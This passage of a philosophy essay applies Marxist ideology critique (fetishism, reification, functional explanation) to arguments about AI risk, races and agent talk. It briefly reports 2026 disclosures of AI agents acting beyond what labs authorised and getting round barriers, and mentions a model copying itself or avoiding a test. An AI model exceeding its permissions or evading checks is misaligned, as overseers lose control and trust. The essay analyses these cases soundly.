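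A forecaster can reply that she is only stating how confident she is, and that a vague word like "possible" would hide her view without making it humbler. If she also states her values openly, she has not made the error. The critic therefore has to show that authors or readers mistake a guess for a measurement. Bareis and colleagues show that the numbers are common and propose that readers mistake them for measurements, but they do not test this.

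They also mostly use words like "many" instead of counts to describe how common each pattern is. They sampled the debate through journals, though by their own account blogs, books and commentaries dominate it. They conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than as plausible trajectories. That goes further than their method allows, because they examined how people argue about AI, and someone can argue badly for a true conclusion. Their closing checklist for readers also asks whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in the subject, which is a sensible question but belongs to genetic criticism.

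### Whether AGI is inevitable

Critics who accuse AI safety of objectification are usually objecting to the belief that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making, objects that stories about superintelligence assume technological progress is inevitable. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the charge in more detail against scenarios in which people gradually lose control as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. He finds that two of these scenarios, one by Kasirzadeh and the other by Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meeting real opposition.

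Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". The word "natural" is a good example of what worries Geuss, since incentives come from markets and laws that people maintain. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

To support the charge, a critic has to show that somebody treats the development of AGI as beyond human control, not just as likely. A forecast that companies will build AGI because they have the money and the motive is about what people will do, like a forecast that a government will lose an election. The critic should also identify a point at which people could realistically choose otherwise.

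Many advocates of AI safety can answer that they deny that AGI is inevitable and campaign on that basis. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, want a moratorium, and the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. Asking for these measures would make little sense if they thought nobody could stop AGI. Even someone who writes a gradual scenario can say that she describes what will happen without opposition in order to provoke opposition. The accusation better fits an executive who says that AGI is coming anyway, so his company should build it.

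### Whether "humanity" has one interest

In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization". A Marxist might answer that most people have never controlled it. The word "our" includes both the owner of a warehouse and a worker in it, but the owner decides what the machines do, and the worker may lose his job to them.

Alignment does not remove the conflict between owners and wage earners. An AI system that did what its designers intended and could do any job would greatly benefit its owner, but it might badly harm anyone who lives on wages. Someone who says that humanity needs alignment may therefore be presenting the owner's interest as everyone's. To establish this, a critic must name the group that benefits, explain how its interest differs from other people's, and show that talk of "humanity" hides the difference. Showing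 that rich people favour alignment is not enough, because they also favour things that benefit everyone, such as clean drinking water.

The obvious reply is that nobody wants to die. Strikers and factory owners fight over wages, but neither wants to be killed in a factory fire. If a system that nobody can control would kill everyone, preventing it is in everyone's interest. Workers also stand to lose their votes and their ability to strike.

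The reply is convincing about extinction, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. People who agree that a catastrophe must not happen may still disagree about who should pay to prevent it, how long a sick person should wait for a drug that AI might help to discover, and who should give orders to an obedient AI system. A safety researcher can justifiably appeal to humanity's interest in survival, but she needs another argument to show that humanity has an interest in her employer's approach to alignment.

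### Whether the race has to be run

Companies and governments often say they must develop AI quickly because their rivals will do so anyway. This could be an example of Geuss's self-fulfilling belief. Jedlička explains the idea with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. In the same way, two companies might race only because each expects the other to.

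Whether that is true depends on what each company gains. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the company choosing, and its rival faces the same choice.

| The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A company that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing (2 rather than 1). With these payoffs, it should race whenever it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race. Both companies could therefore correctly predict that the other will race, and end up racing even though both would have preferred that they both hold back.

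If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The company's expectations then no longer matter, and the belief is not self-fulfilling. The bakers in the earlier example were in this position, because the cheaper method was more profitable whether or not their competitors adopted it. A critic who attributes the AI race to this kind of capitalist competition therefore cannot easily also claim that the race exists only because people believe in it.

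A critic who makes the self-fulfilling charge must show that the companies' situation resembles the first case, for example with evidence that one company would slow down if it could verify that the others had. She must also show that the people who cite the race overlook their own part in it. An executive who says he would stop if his rivals verifiably stopped knows that his conduct and theirs depend on each other, so he is not making Geuss's error. He may also have good independent evidence that they will not stop.

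The political theorist Jon Elster, in another chapter of Eagleton's reader, describes a related mistake. A dependent man in the ancient world could see that he would be worse off without his master, and conclude that a society without masters would be intolerable. Elster suspects a similar illusion behind the idea that serfs and feudal lords made a voluntary exchange. The lord did protect his serfs, but mainly against other lords, much as a gangster offers protection from rival gangsters. A company that says the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead may be right that things would get worse if it alone dropped out, but it may still be offering protection against companies much like itself.

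### El Louadi and the record of 2023 to 2025

All of these charges could be correct even if advanced AI is extremely dangerous. To show that it isn't, a critic has to argue about the technology, as El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, does in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues against Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman AI probably arrives by 2027. He traces both to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014. According to this argument, a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better designer, and so on, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. If those machines pursued the wrong goals, people might be unable to stop them.

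El Louadi finds none of this in the record of 2023 to 2025. He reports that attempts at self-improvement made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, that human researchers devised every major advance in how models work, and that progress followed spending on computing without any sudden jump. He regards false answers, bias and flattery of users as ordinary engineering faults. He thinks the flattery shows too much deference to people, which is the opposite of how a power-seeking machine would behave.

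Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. His graph of smooth progress plots the improvement that a published scaling law predicts from the growth in computing power, not measured performance, so it could not have shown models improving themselves. In another graph, annual research spending rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the maximum. He also quotes McKenzie and colleagues' review of self-improvement research, which is missing from his list of references.

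El Louadi's appeal to sixty years without an intelligence explosion proves little, because Good expected one only after people built a machine better than themselves at designing machines, and they may not have built one yet. A lack of even partial progress toward such a machine would count against Good's argument, but a critic would need current evidence of it, and El Louadi concedes that data to 2025 do not rule out later acceleration.

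Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That contradicts El Louadi's claim that the pace has not changed. But faster progress does not by itself show that AI systems are driving their own improvement, because companies could get the same result by spending more or finding better training methods.

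### From false to ideological

Even if El Louadi were right about every technical point, he would have shown only that people have poor grounds for expecting a catastrophe. But he also calls the risk thesis an "ideological distraction" that diverts money and attention, helps dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms. These are claims about newspapers, regulators and voters, so graphs of model performance cannot support them. El Louadi relies heavily on statements by two prominent critics of the industry, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff. They may be right, but their agreement is not a measurement of these effects.

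To call a failed forecast ideological, a critic would have to show that the forecasters made an error like those Geuss lists, such as treating the decisions of a few companies as a law of nature.

Some philosophers think that looking for false beliefs misses the point. *Ideology as Relativized A Priori* argues that ideology is a framework, shaped by social practice, that precedes particular beliefs and determines what people can think at all. A critic who holds this view could accept every forecast in *AI 2027* and still object that the forecasters can picture a machine ending the world more easily than a change in who owns the machine. Neither refuting nor confirming the forecasts would affect this objection. But the critic would still need to explain which thoughts the framework excludes and how anyone could tell. It evidently doesn't exclude the thought that nobody should build superintelligence,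 since some of the best-known people in AI safety say this in public.

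## Fetishism, reification and the treatment of AI systems as agents

Marxists use the term fetishism for the mistake of attributing to a thing a power that it has only through relations between people. This mistake can obscure the role of a machine's owner. For example, "AI will take your job" leaves out the employer, who has to decide to dismiss you. Several writers on the left now make the same complaint about descriptions of AI systems as agents that pursue goals. If they are right, this undermines the AI risk belief, since many versions of it depend on such descriptions.

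### Commodity fetishism

In *Capital*, Marx introduces the idea of fetishism with a wooden table. As a useful object, the table is not mysterious, because a carpenter has just changed the shape of some wood. It becomes puzzling when somebody offers it for sale, because it then has a value that nobody could discover by examining the wood.

Marx's explanation starts from the fact that people in a market economy work separately, without agreeing on who will make what, and mostly come into contact when they trade. A weaver who needs a table sells her linen and finds out what the money will buy, rather than arranging to swap a week of weaving for a week of carpentry. By trading this way, people treat very different kinds of work as amounts of the same thing, usually without realising it. They see only a price, so a relation between the weaver's work and the carpenter's looks like a relation between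 linen and tables.

Once prices stabilize, they seem to come from the goods themselves. In Marx's example, a ton of iron and two ounces of gold seem as naturally equal in value as a pound of iron and a pound of gold are in weight. Prices also change without anyone deciding to change them. If the price of linen halves, a weaver may lose her living, although the only cause is that other people have started weaving faster or buying less. Marx says that the producers' own social action appears to them as "the action of objects, which rule the producers". He compares this to religion, in which, he thinks, people treat the products of their own brains as living beings. A medieval serf, by contrast, could see whose land he was working on and for how long.

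Marx explains prices by labour time, but much of his account of fetishism would hold without the labour theory of value. Even if supply and demand set the price of linen, the weaver would still experience other people's choices as a number she cannot control.

### Why an explanation does not remove it

Marx did not think a good explanation would dispel fetishism, though people often describe it as that kind of illusion. He thought the discovery that value expresses labour was a landmark in human history, but that it left the appearance intact, much as the air stayed the same after chemists discovered which gases it contains. A weaver who has read all of *Capital* still has to sell her linen at the market price. Marx expected the appearance to disappear only when people freely joined together to run production according to a plan.

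Geras explains in *Essence and Appearance* that the appearance persists because value relations are real. In a market society, people do deal with each other through goods and money. But they are wrong to think that things have their social properties by nature, as if money produced interest the way pear trees bear pears. Geras criticises two sociologists, Berger and Pullberg, for defining alienation as the process by which people forget that they produced the world they live in. He replies that if people had only forgotten this, reminding them would be enough to end their alienation.

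Geras also warns against the opposite mistake of calling social forms fictions, as some eighteenth-century writers did when they said the value of gold and silver was imaginary. But a tenant who understands that money's value comes from social relations still owes rent. Geras therefore separates two aspects of fetishism: people's misunderstanding of their social relations, and the real control those relations have over them.

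### Reification from Lukács to Honneth

*Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat* (Lukács, 1923) extended Marx's analysis from the market to all of life under capitalism. In reification, a relation between people takes on the character of a thing and acquires what Lukács calls a "phantom objectivity". In a factory, for example, managers divide a job into small operations, time each one, and treat the worker's own habits as sources of error. The worker must fit into a process that was running before he arrived. Lukács calls the worker's attitude contemplative, because he watches the process without expecting to influence it, even though he is part of it.

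Lukács adds that people can learn the laws of such a process and profit from them without being able to change it. An investor today might study forecasts of AGI, buy shares in a chip company and make a lot of money without ever thinking of herself as one of the people bringing AGI closer.

To call this way of living distorted, Lukács needed some idea of an undistorted one. Honneth (2006) explains in *Reification* that Lukács's official standard, drawn from German idealism, was that human activity is undistorted only when people can regard the world as their own product. Honneth objects that anything people didn't make would then count as reification. He also doubts that market exchange alone could transform every part of life, and suggests that large modern societies need people to sometimes treat each other in a calculating way.

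Honneth prefers a more modest idea that he also finds in Lukács. On this view, people are normally involved with one another and care about what happens, and some of this survives even when they come to see themselves as detached observers. He eventually defines reification as "forgetfulness of recognition", meaning that people lose sight of their prior recognition of others. Jütten (2010), in *What is Reification?*, argues that this account fails on its own terms, and a reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds Honneth's claim to be reformulating Lukács somewhat misleading. Geras's reply to Berger and Pullberg may also apply to Honneth. If reification is a kind of forgetting, it is unclear why a reminder would not cure it, unless the forgetting has a cause that the reminder leaves in place.

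In all these versions, reification means treating people, or relations between people, as things. Calling an AI system an agent does the reverse by treating a thing as something like a person. A company may do both, but each claim needs its own evidence. Proof that a company treats its data labellers like software would not show that the company is wrong to treat its software as an agent.

### "The Fetishism of AI" and enchanted determinism

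John Bellamy Foster's *The Fetishism of AI* (Monthly Review, May 2026) applies Marx's concept of fetishism to AI. Foster argues that AI's expansion seems unstoppable because people see AI as the embodiment of a pure computational logic and market relations as natural, and so assume that AI must serve the accumulation of capital.

Foster relies heavily on Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of Southern California. Her *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces AI to its material sources, such as a lithium mine in Nevada. She writes that AI "is neither artificial nor intelligent" and calls it a "registry of power". The term "the cloud" makes buildings full of computers sound like a natural phenomenon, and Foster quotes Tung-Hui Hu, who describes it as a metaphor for private ownership.

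Crawford calls the usual view of AI "enchanted determinism", a term she had used with Alexander Campolo in 2020. People see AI systems as enchanted because they seem to come from beyond the known world, and as deterministic because they seem to find patterns that predict everyday life with certainty. This view has a utopian form, in which AI solves every problem, and a dystopian form, in which AI is the greatest danger. Crawford calls the two forms "metaphysical twins". She thinks the picture of AI as a disembodied brain, independent of its makers, distracts people from asking whom AI serves and what harm it does.

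In *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, Demos (2026) likewise says that techno-populism rests on a "boomer-doomer dialectic". He starts from a 2023 video by Daniel Felstead and Jenn Leung that sets the position of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, against that of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Altman and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but Altman runs a company that builds it and Yudkowsky wants a moratorium. Their shared assumption doesn't make both of them wrong. "Determinism" also describes sellers of predictive policing software much better than it describes the pessimists, many of whom are worried because they can't predict what an advanced system would do.

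The twins aside, the case against describing AI systems as agents seems to go like this:

1. Companies, journalists and safety researchers describe AI systems as agents with goals.
2. The systems get their powers from workers, data, owners and infrastructure.
3. People who hear the description lose sight of those relations.
4. Responsibility for what the systems do therefore moves from their owners to the machines.

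### What "agent" means

When companies describe their systems as agents, they usually mean software that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. An agent in this functional sense is a system that chooses actions according to how well they are likely to achieve a result, and changes them when circumstances change.

A chess program, for example, finds another attack if its opponent blocks the first. A player who says that the program "wants" her bishop can predict its moves quite well without supposing that it feels anything. Most arguments for AI risk assume only that a system that is very good at finding ways to reach a target might find some that its designers would have forbidden, whether or not it has a mind. Saying that AI is not really intelligent therefore does not answer these arguments.

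The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. In *The Fetish of Autonomy*, Kirk rightly rejects the presentation of AI as an autonomous force that does not depend on human labour. But the word can also mean that a system acts without a person approving each step. A driverless car that depends on thousands of badly paid workers can still be autonomous in this second sense, and it can run someone over without a human driver.

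### Social powers and technical powers

The evidence that AI depends on people and materials is overwhelming. Foster reports that miners in Congo earn a dollar or two a day digging cobalt with picks and shovels. But something people have made can still behave in ways none of them intended. Prices, for example, come entirely from what people do, yet they can ruin Marx's weaver without anyone having planned it.

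An AI system's abilities also differ from a commodity's value. Marx says that value has no connection with a commodity's physical properties. A gold coin has the same physical properties on a desert island, but it buys nothing there. A system that can find security flaws in software can do so because of its training, its code and the computers it runs on, and it would keep that ability if a workers' cooperative took over the company. In Marx's terms, the ability belongs to the system's use-value, which he did not find mysterious.

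Other powers of AI do depend on social relations. If a system can draft contracts, it is still the employer who dismisses the paralegal, and dismissal matters to her because she lives on wages. The fetishism charge therefore applies well to the claim that "AI will destroy jobs". It applies less well to "AI could break into the controls of a power station", although people did decide to connect both the station and the AI system to the internet.

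In *History And Class Consciousness At 100*, Spectre's discussion of Lukács's book, Kavoulakos cautions Marxists against confusing reification, which is peculiar to capitalism, with objectification, which underlies all social organisation. A similar caution applies to AI. If a publicly owned laboratory would find its systems just as hard to control, capitalism does not explain the difficulty, though it might still explain why a private company would release the systems anyway.

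### What the description conceals

An experiment could test whether talk of AI agents makes people forget the owners. One group could read that "the system deleted the records", and another that "the company let its system delete the records". The researcher would ask both groups who should pay for the damage. Foster argues from the history and political economy of AI, which cannot settle how people would answer.

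Foster also has difficulty avoiding this language. In a passage on "model collapse", the deterioration of systems trained on the output of other AI systems, he gives AI an "insatiable appetite". He says that AI systems, driven by capital accumulation and "their own inner technological logic", will end up consuming themselves. The rest of his article makes clear that he has not forgotten the systems' owners, and a safety researcher who writes that a model "tried" to avoid a test deserves the same charitable reading.

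A more worrying example comes from Foster's account of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. He writes that Anthropic generated as many as a thousand prioritised targets in the first 24 hours. Whether or not the figure is accurate, the sentence leaves out the officers who decided what to strike. The omission does little harm in his article, because he has just said that the United States used Anthropic's model, but it could do more harm in a headline without that context.

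Companies can also avoid responsibility without calling anything an agent. In 2017, the American military began Project Maven, which used AI to search drone footage. More than three thousand Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel its contract. According to Foster, Google moved the argument from whether AI should be used in war to whether it might "kill people incorrectly". If so, the company replaced a question about its own decision with one about a machine's accuracy.

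### Who is responsible

Even if people do think of AI systems as agents, the owners can still be blamed for what the systems do. We expect a dog's owner to keep it under control because the dog can act on its own. A company that warns that its system may pursue unintended goals has also admitted that it knew of the risk, which could make its legal position worse.

In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had acted beyond what the laboratories had authorised. Someone worried about AI risk can read these disclosures as evidence of machine agency, because the systems reached a target in ways nobody had chosen for them. A critic concerned with fetishism might instead see company negligence blamed on the machine, because the company sets the task, gives the system its access, builds the barriers and decides how closely to watch.

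The two readings are compatible. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger mauls a visitor, we need to know about both the keeper and the tiger. If an AI system only did what its instructions and permissions allowed, negligence explains most of what happened. If it got round barriers that competent engineers had good reason to trust, its behaviour needs an explanation too, though the company may still be to blame for running it.

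A sound charge of fetishism has to concern a particular case. The critic should name the power that someone attributes to the AI system and show that the system has it only through relations between people. She also has to show that the speaker or the audience overlooks those relations, because shorthand does not mislead people who understand it as shorthand. If her complaint is about responsibility, she should say whose decisions the account leaves out and what those people avoided as a result.

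Suppose a bank tells a customer that "the algorithm" refused her loan. The algorithm can refuse loans only because the bank lets it. The customer may not know who set the threshold, and the bank avoids defending its policy to her. The charge of fetishism succeeds in this case, but it fails against a researcher who warns that a future system might copy itself onto other computers, because that would be a technical ability, no matter how many people had helped to create it.

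### Capital as a runaway machine

Marx himself describes a human creation that escapes human control. In a later chapter of *Capital*, he considers a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. The merchant wants more money than he started with. Since any sum could be larger, he never fully achieves this, and he puts the £110 back into trade. Marx writes as if value itself were acting, changing from money into goods and back into more money, and calls the capitalist the conscious representative of this movement. Geras quotes a passage from the third volume in which capital becomes an "independent social power" opposed to society. The capitalist is subject to it too, because competitors will overtake him if he stops reinvesting.

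The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared runaway AI with the corporation in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that gets better and better at picking strawberries until it turns the whole world into strawberry fields. Chiang replied that corporations already behave this way, since they pursue a single aim and disregard the damage. He said that both lack insight, by which he meant the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He suggested that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine superintelligence, they end up imagining unrestrained capitalism.

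Musk may find the strawberry story so convincing because he projects his own business methods onto the machine, but he could do that and still be right about the machine. Chiang's comparison with corporations gives the fear a precedent. If corporations can pursue a narrow target, resist correction and injure the people who keep them going, then something without a mind of its own can do the same. Anyone who accepts Marx's account of capital has less reason than most people to find this idea absurd.

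The precedent is imperfect because a corporation acts through employees, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. An AI system might act without such people, which would make it harder to restrain. On the other hand, humanity has survived centuries of capitalism, so a process nobody controls can do terrible harm without killing everyone.

Stopping capital and stopping a dangerous AI system would also require different things. Capital's power consists of relations between people, so on Marx's account it would end if they organised production differently. That change might also remove much of the pressure to build dangerous AI, but it would not disable a system already running on computers its owners did not control.

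## Functional critique and the demand for a mechanism

Marx could write about capital as if it acted by itself because he also described what merchants and factory owners do to keep it moving. Critics of AI safety often leave out that kind of description. They argue that capital needs people to fear AI, and treat this need as the reason people do. Elster objected to this kind of argument among Marxists, pointing out that capital is not a collective actor with "eyes that see and hands that move". For capital's need to produce the fear, people have to do things such as write press releases, award grants or hire researchers.

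The sentence "AI safety serves capital" can mean that AI companies benefit from belief in AI risk, that this benefit makes the belief objectionable, or that the belief exists or persists because the companies benefit from it. Only the third claim is a functional explanation. A critic who says that AI safety exists because it serves capital is making that claim, whether or not she means to.

The fact that something benefits a group does not by itself explain why it exists. *Discussion Issues on Functional Explanations*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of someone who says that heavy snow is common in northern Wisconsin because cross-country skiers need it. The skiers do need it, but the snow would fall without them. Roberts calls the textbook theory of ideology, in which ideology exists because it benefits the ruling class, "worthless".

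A critic can make a good functional criticism in Geuss's sense without explaining what sustains the belief, but she needs that explanation to predict what would change people's minds. If the companies' gains sustain the belief, it should fade when the gains stop, and better arguments against it may make little difference. If something else sustains it, removing the companies' money might leave it as popular as before.

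A critic should also say whether she is explaining how a belief began or why it has lasted. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, long before OpenAI existed, so the idea's benefits to OpenAI can't explain where it came from, though they might explain why it is so widespread now. Marx drew a similar distinction about the Statute of Labourers of 1349, an English law that held down wages after the plague. He called the plague the law's pretext rather than its cause, because laws of this kind lasted for centuries after the plague ended.

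### Cohen's defence

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the best-known Marxist defence of functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer 1986) reprinted the relevant chapter alongside an essay by Elster. Cohen and Elster belonged to a group that wanted to test Marx's ideas with the tools of analytic philosophy and economics, and they disagreed about whether functional explanation would survive that test.

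Cohen's main example is an industry in which small workshops grow into large factories, and the growth makes each unit cheaper to produce. He explains the growth by a fact that was true before it happened, that larger factories in this industry would be cheaper to run. The savings themselves can't have caused the growth, because they came after it. Applied to AI, the claim would be that the industry was already in a position where fear of its products would help it, and that the fear spread because of this.

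Cohen supports such an explanation by appealing to what he calls a consequence law. Elster writes its form as "If (if A, then B), then A". If A is the spread of a belief and B is a gain for the companies, the law is that a belief spreads whenever its spread would help the companies. Someone who had established this law could use it to explain a particular case without knowing how the companies' gain led the belief to spread.

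Cohen notes that meeting a need is not enough for a functional explanation. He imagines ten communities that are close to collapse because they lack a religion. A prophet visits each of them, but only one accepts his teaching, and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but its members converted because they liked the prophet's looks, so the need does not explain the conversion.

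Most people who defend a functional explanation eventually have to admit that they don't know the mechanism behind it. Cohen thinks they may still have good evidence for it. A person who has never heard of oxygen can be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone who knows no genetics but sees one insect species after another become resistant to new pesticides can reasonably conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them. Cohen admits that social scientists rarely have evidence this good, but adds that their other explanations also rest on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand.

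The insect example is persuasive because the same thing keeps happening. A critic of AI safety has only one AI industry to look at, and it is young. She could include other industries, but some seem to be counterexamples. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades persuading people that cigarettes were safer than they are. If the law is that beliefs spread when they help an industry, she needs to say in advance when an industry gains from people fearing its product and when it gains from people trusting it. Otherwise she can fit the law to whatever people believe.

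### Elster's conditions

Elster's definition of functional explanation in Roemer's collection has several parts, and an argument about AI safety could fail on any of them.

Functional explanations apply only to patterns of behaviour that persist, because only these can have effects that influence their own later course. The signing of the 2023 statement on extinction was a single event, so it can't have a functional explanation, though the continuing popularity of such statements might.

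The explanation must also appeal to actual rather than intended consequences. If a company spreads fear of AI in order to raise money, Elster would call that an intentional explanation. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of another chapter by Elster, attributes a similar restriction to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose principle covers benefits that are "unintended and unrecognized". Cohen, by contrast, allows functional explanations to work through deliberate action. A critic who finds a memo revealing such a scheme needn't worry about which label applies, but the memo is evidence of a plan rather than a tendency of capitalism.

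The critic has to say whom or what the consequences benefit. Elster complains that Marxists sometimes mean the ruling class and sometimes society as a whole, and that they can choose how far into the future to look. A safety rule might cost the AI companies money this year, protect them from competitors in five years and hurt every employer who wanted cheaper AI in the meantime. A critic who picks the beneficiary and the date after the fact will nearly always find that somebody gained.

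Finally, there has to be feedback, meaning that the behaviour's consequences help maintain similar behaviour later. For AI safety, the belief would have to benefit the companies, and that benefit would have to help maintain the belief.

Elster calls it "naive" functionalism to explain a belief by its benefit without showing how the benefit produces the belief, and he finds this throughout Marx and later Marxists. One reason such explanations fail is that the belief and its benefit may share a cause. He takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the poor in classical antiquity resigned themselves to their position because it was too painful to resent something so hopeless. Extreme inequality caused this resignation and also made it useful to the rulers. The resignation therefore appeared just when the rulers could use it, although its usefulness did not help produce it.

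The same thing may have happened with AI. When systems improve quickly, more people worry about them and more investors want to own shares in the companies that build them. Fear and company valuations would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Elster raises another difficulty with the same example. Suppose the rulers would have manipulated the poor into submission if necessary, but the poor had already submitted on their own. Submission would then always appear when the rulers needed it, even though the rulers did not cause it in this case. Similarly, an AI company might be willing to pay for articles about extinction but find that people were already writing them for free.

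Elster eventually conceded that Cohen's position is hard to fault in principle. His remaining objections are practical. Historians have too few cases to establish consequence laws (capitalism, for instance, arose only once), and they will usually learn more by looking for the mechanism than by collecting further cases. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms gives functional explanation a better foundation than Cohen's laws do. For AI safety, at least, looking for mechanisms is the more promising approach, because there are too few AI industries to establish a law but plenty of grants, job offers and newspaper articles to examine.

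### Ways a benefit could have its effect

Cohen calls an account of how a functional explanation works an "elaboration", and he describes four kinds. In a **purposive** elaboration, people see the benefit and act to get it, as when managers enlarge a factory because they know this will cut costs. In a **Darwinian** elaboration, nobody has to see the benefit. For example, some firms grow because their owners enjoy running something big, competition ruins the firms that stayed small, and the average factory ends up larger. Cohen finds traces of this idea in Marx's account of ideology. Thinkers produce various ideas for their own reasons, and the ideas that suit a powerful class last.

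A **Lamarckian** elaboration is named after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that an animal's organs adapt as it uses them. Cohen thinks that ideas are similarly flexible, and that "one change of emphasis, one slurred inference" can reverse what they imply. For example, a warning that nobody should build superintelligence could gradually become a warning that careless people shouldn't build it, which a company can use in its marketing. Cohen's remaining kind is **self-deception**, in which the benefit influences people's thinking without their fully admitting it.

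He also thinks Marxists are too frightened of sounding like conspiracy theorists. According to the historian Christopher Hill, English nobles and gentry defended the bishops in 1641 because they doubted that they could control the state without the church, and some said so openly. Powerful people meet at work and at dinner, and they can arrive at a common policy without all being in one room. So a critic may suggest that AI executives and investors have coordinated, provided she looks for evidence.

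### Rosen's doubt

The philosopher Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, restates his argument from a 1996 book against the idea that societies produce the beliefs they need. He distinguishes the claim that an ideology sustains a social order from the claim that the ideology exists because it sustains that order, and he thinks the theory of ideology requires both claims.

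Rosen compares a society with a species. We can explain giraffes' long necks by their usefulness for reaching leaves only because we know how individual giraffes live, breed and die. Marxists have no comparable account of how societies work. As Buchanan and Levinson note, Marx never clearly explained how ideologies make workers comply. Rosen thinks that many later theorists, including Althusser and Habermas, assumed that capitalism generates the beliefs that sustain it, and then asked how it does so.

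Rosen wants to know why everyone else would share beliefs that suit their rulers. It doesn't surprise him that the rulers hold them. It is fairly easy to see why an AI company's chief executive might think the world is safer with his company in the lead, but harder to explain why a graduate student or a civil servant would think so too.

Rosen also doubts that people put up with injustice because they hold false beliefs. He imagines a lone gunman holding hostages. Each hostage knows that together they could overpower him, but they have no way to coordinate. Workers who don't resist the introduction of AI may be in the same position. If so, their inaction is not evidence that talk of extinction has distracted them.

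Rosen's objection is good against the claim that capitalism as a whole produces the fear of AI. It is weaker against a claim about a particular foundation or newspaper, where we know that someone chooses which projects to fund or which articles to print. Elster's comparison of societies with species raises a problem for such a claim too, because he argues that social conditions usually change faster than institutions can adapt. If grants last three years and the companies' interests change every six months, funders may well be selecting beliefs that suited the companies some time ago.

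### Five candidate mechanisms for AI safety

For each mechanism below, a critic can say what she would expect to find if it operated and what would count against it.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate promotion | Companies or investors spread the belief because they expect to gain. | Plans to do so in internal documents, or campaigns that stop once the belief becomes costly. | Companies promote the belief just as hard when it costs them money. |
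| Selective funding | Funders renew work whose conclusions suit the companies. | Among equally good projects, those with convenient conclusions get renewed more often. | The difference disappears when researchers compare projects of equal quality. |
| Hiring and promotion | Employers choose and advance people with convenient views. | Equally able people with inconvenient views get fewer offers or stay in junior posts. | They advance just as fast. |
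| Media selection | Outlets that depend on the companies prefer stories that suit them. | Outlets that rely on company advertising or interviews run more of these stories than others do. | Outlets with no such ties run just as many. |
| Motivated reasoning | People persuade themselves of what suits their income or self-image. | Their views change after they acquire a stake, with no new evidence. | Their views stay the same when they gain or lose the stake. |

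Deliberate promotion need not involve lying. Bevir (1996), in *Ideology as Distorted Belief*, describes a politician who thinks a worldwide slump and his own government's incompetence together caused a depression, but mentions only the slump. What he says may be true, but he is still deceiving people. An executive who sincerely fears extinction could likewise talk only about that risk to avoid discussing wages.

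Motivated reasoning is harder to detect, since the person can't report it. Bevir's example is a politician who sincerely predicts that he will win an election while preparing to move out of his official residence, which shows what he really expects. An executive who keeps building AI may still believe it is dangerous, as the bakery example showed. It would be more revealing if he warned that criminals could do terrible harm with his company's model but left the computers that held it unguarded.

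A critic who suspects motivated reasoning must also say which belief the motive would produce. An engineer with shares in an AI company may like to think that his work could decide the fate of the world, but he may equally like to think that it couldn't hurt anyone. If the critic would call either belief motivated, the motive doesn't explain why he holds one rather than the other.

Media selection raises a different problem. If editors print stories about extinction because readers click on them, the belief spreads and the companies benefit, but their benefit does not help spread it. A functional explanation requires that the companies' gain influence what gets printed.

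### An invented example of selection without conspiracy

Suppose funders support 100 research projects on AI. Fifty reach conclusions that suit the AI companies, for instance that careful companies should go ahead under light regulation. The other fifty reach conclusions that don't suit them, for instance that the companies should stop. In each funding round, the funders renew 80 per cent of the projects in the first group and 40 per cent of those in the second. No new projects start, and no researcher changes her mind.

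| Funding rounds completed | Congenial projects | Uncongenial projects | Congenial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 3 | about 26 | about 3 | 89% |

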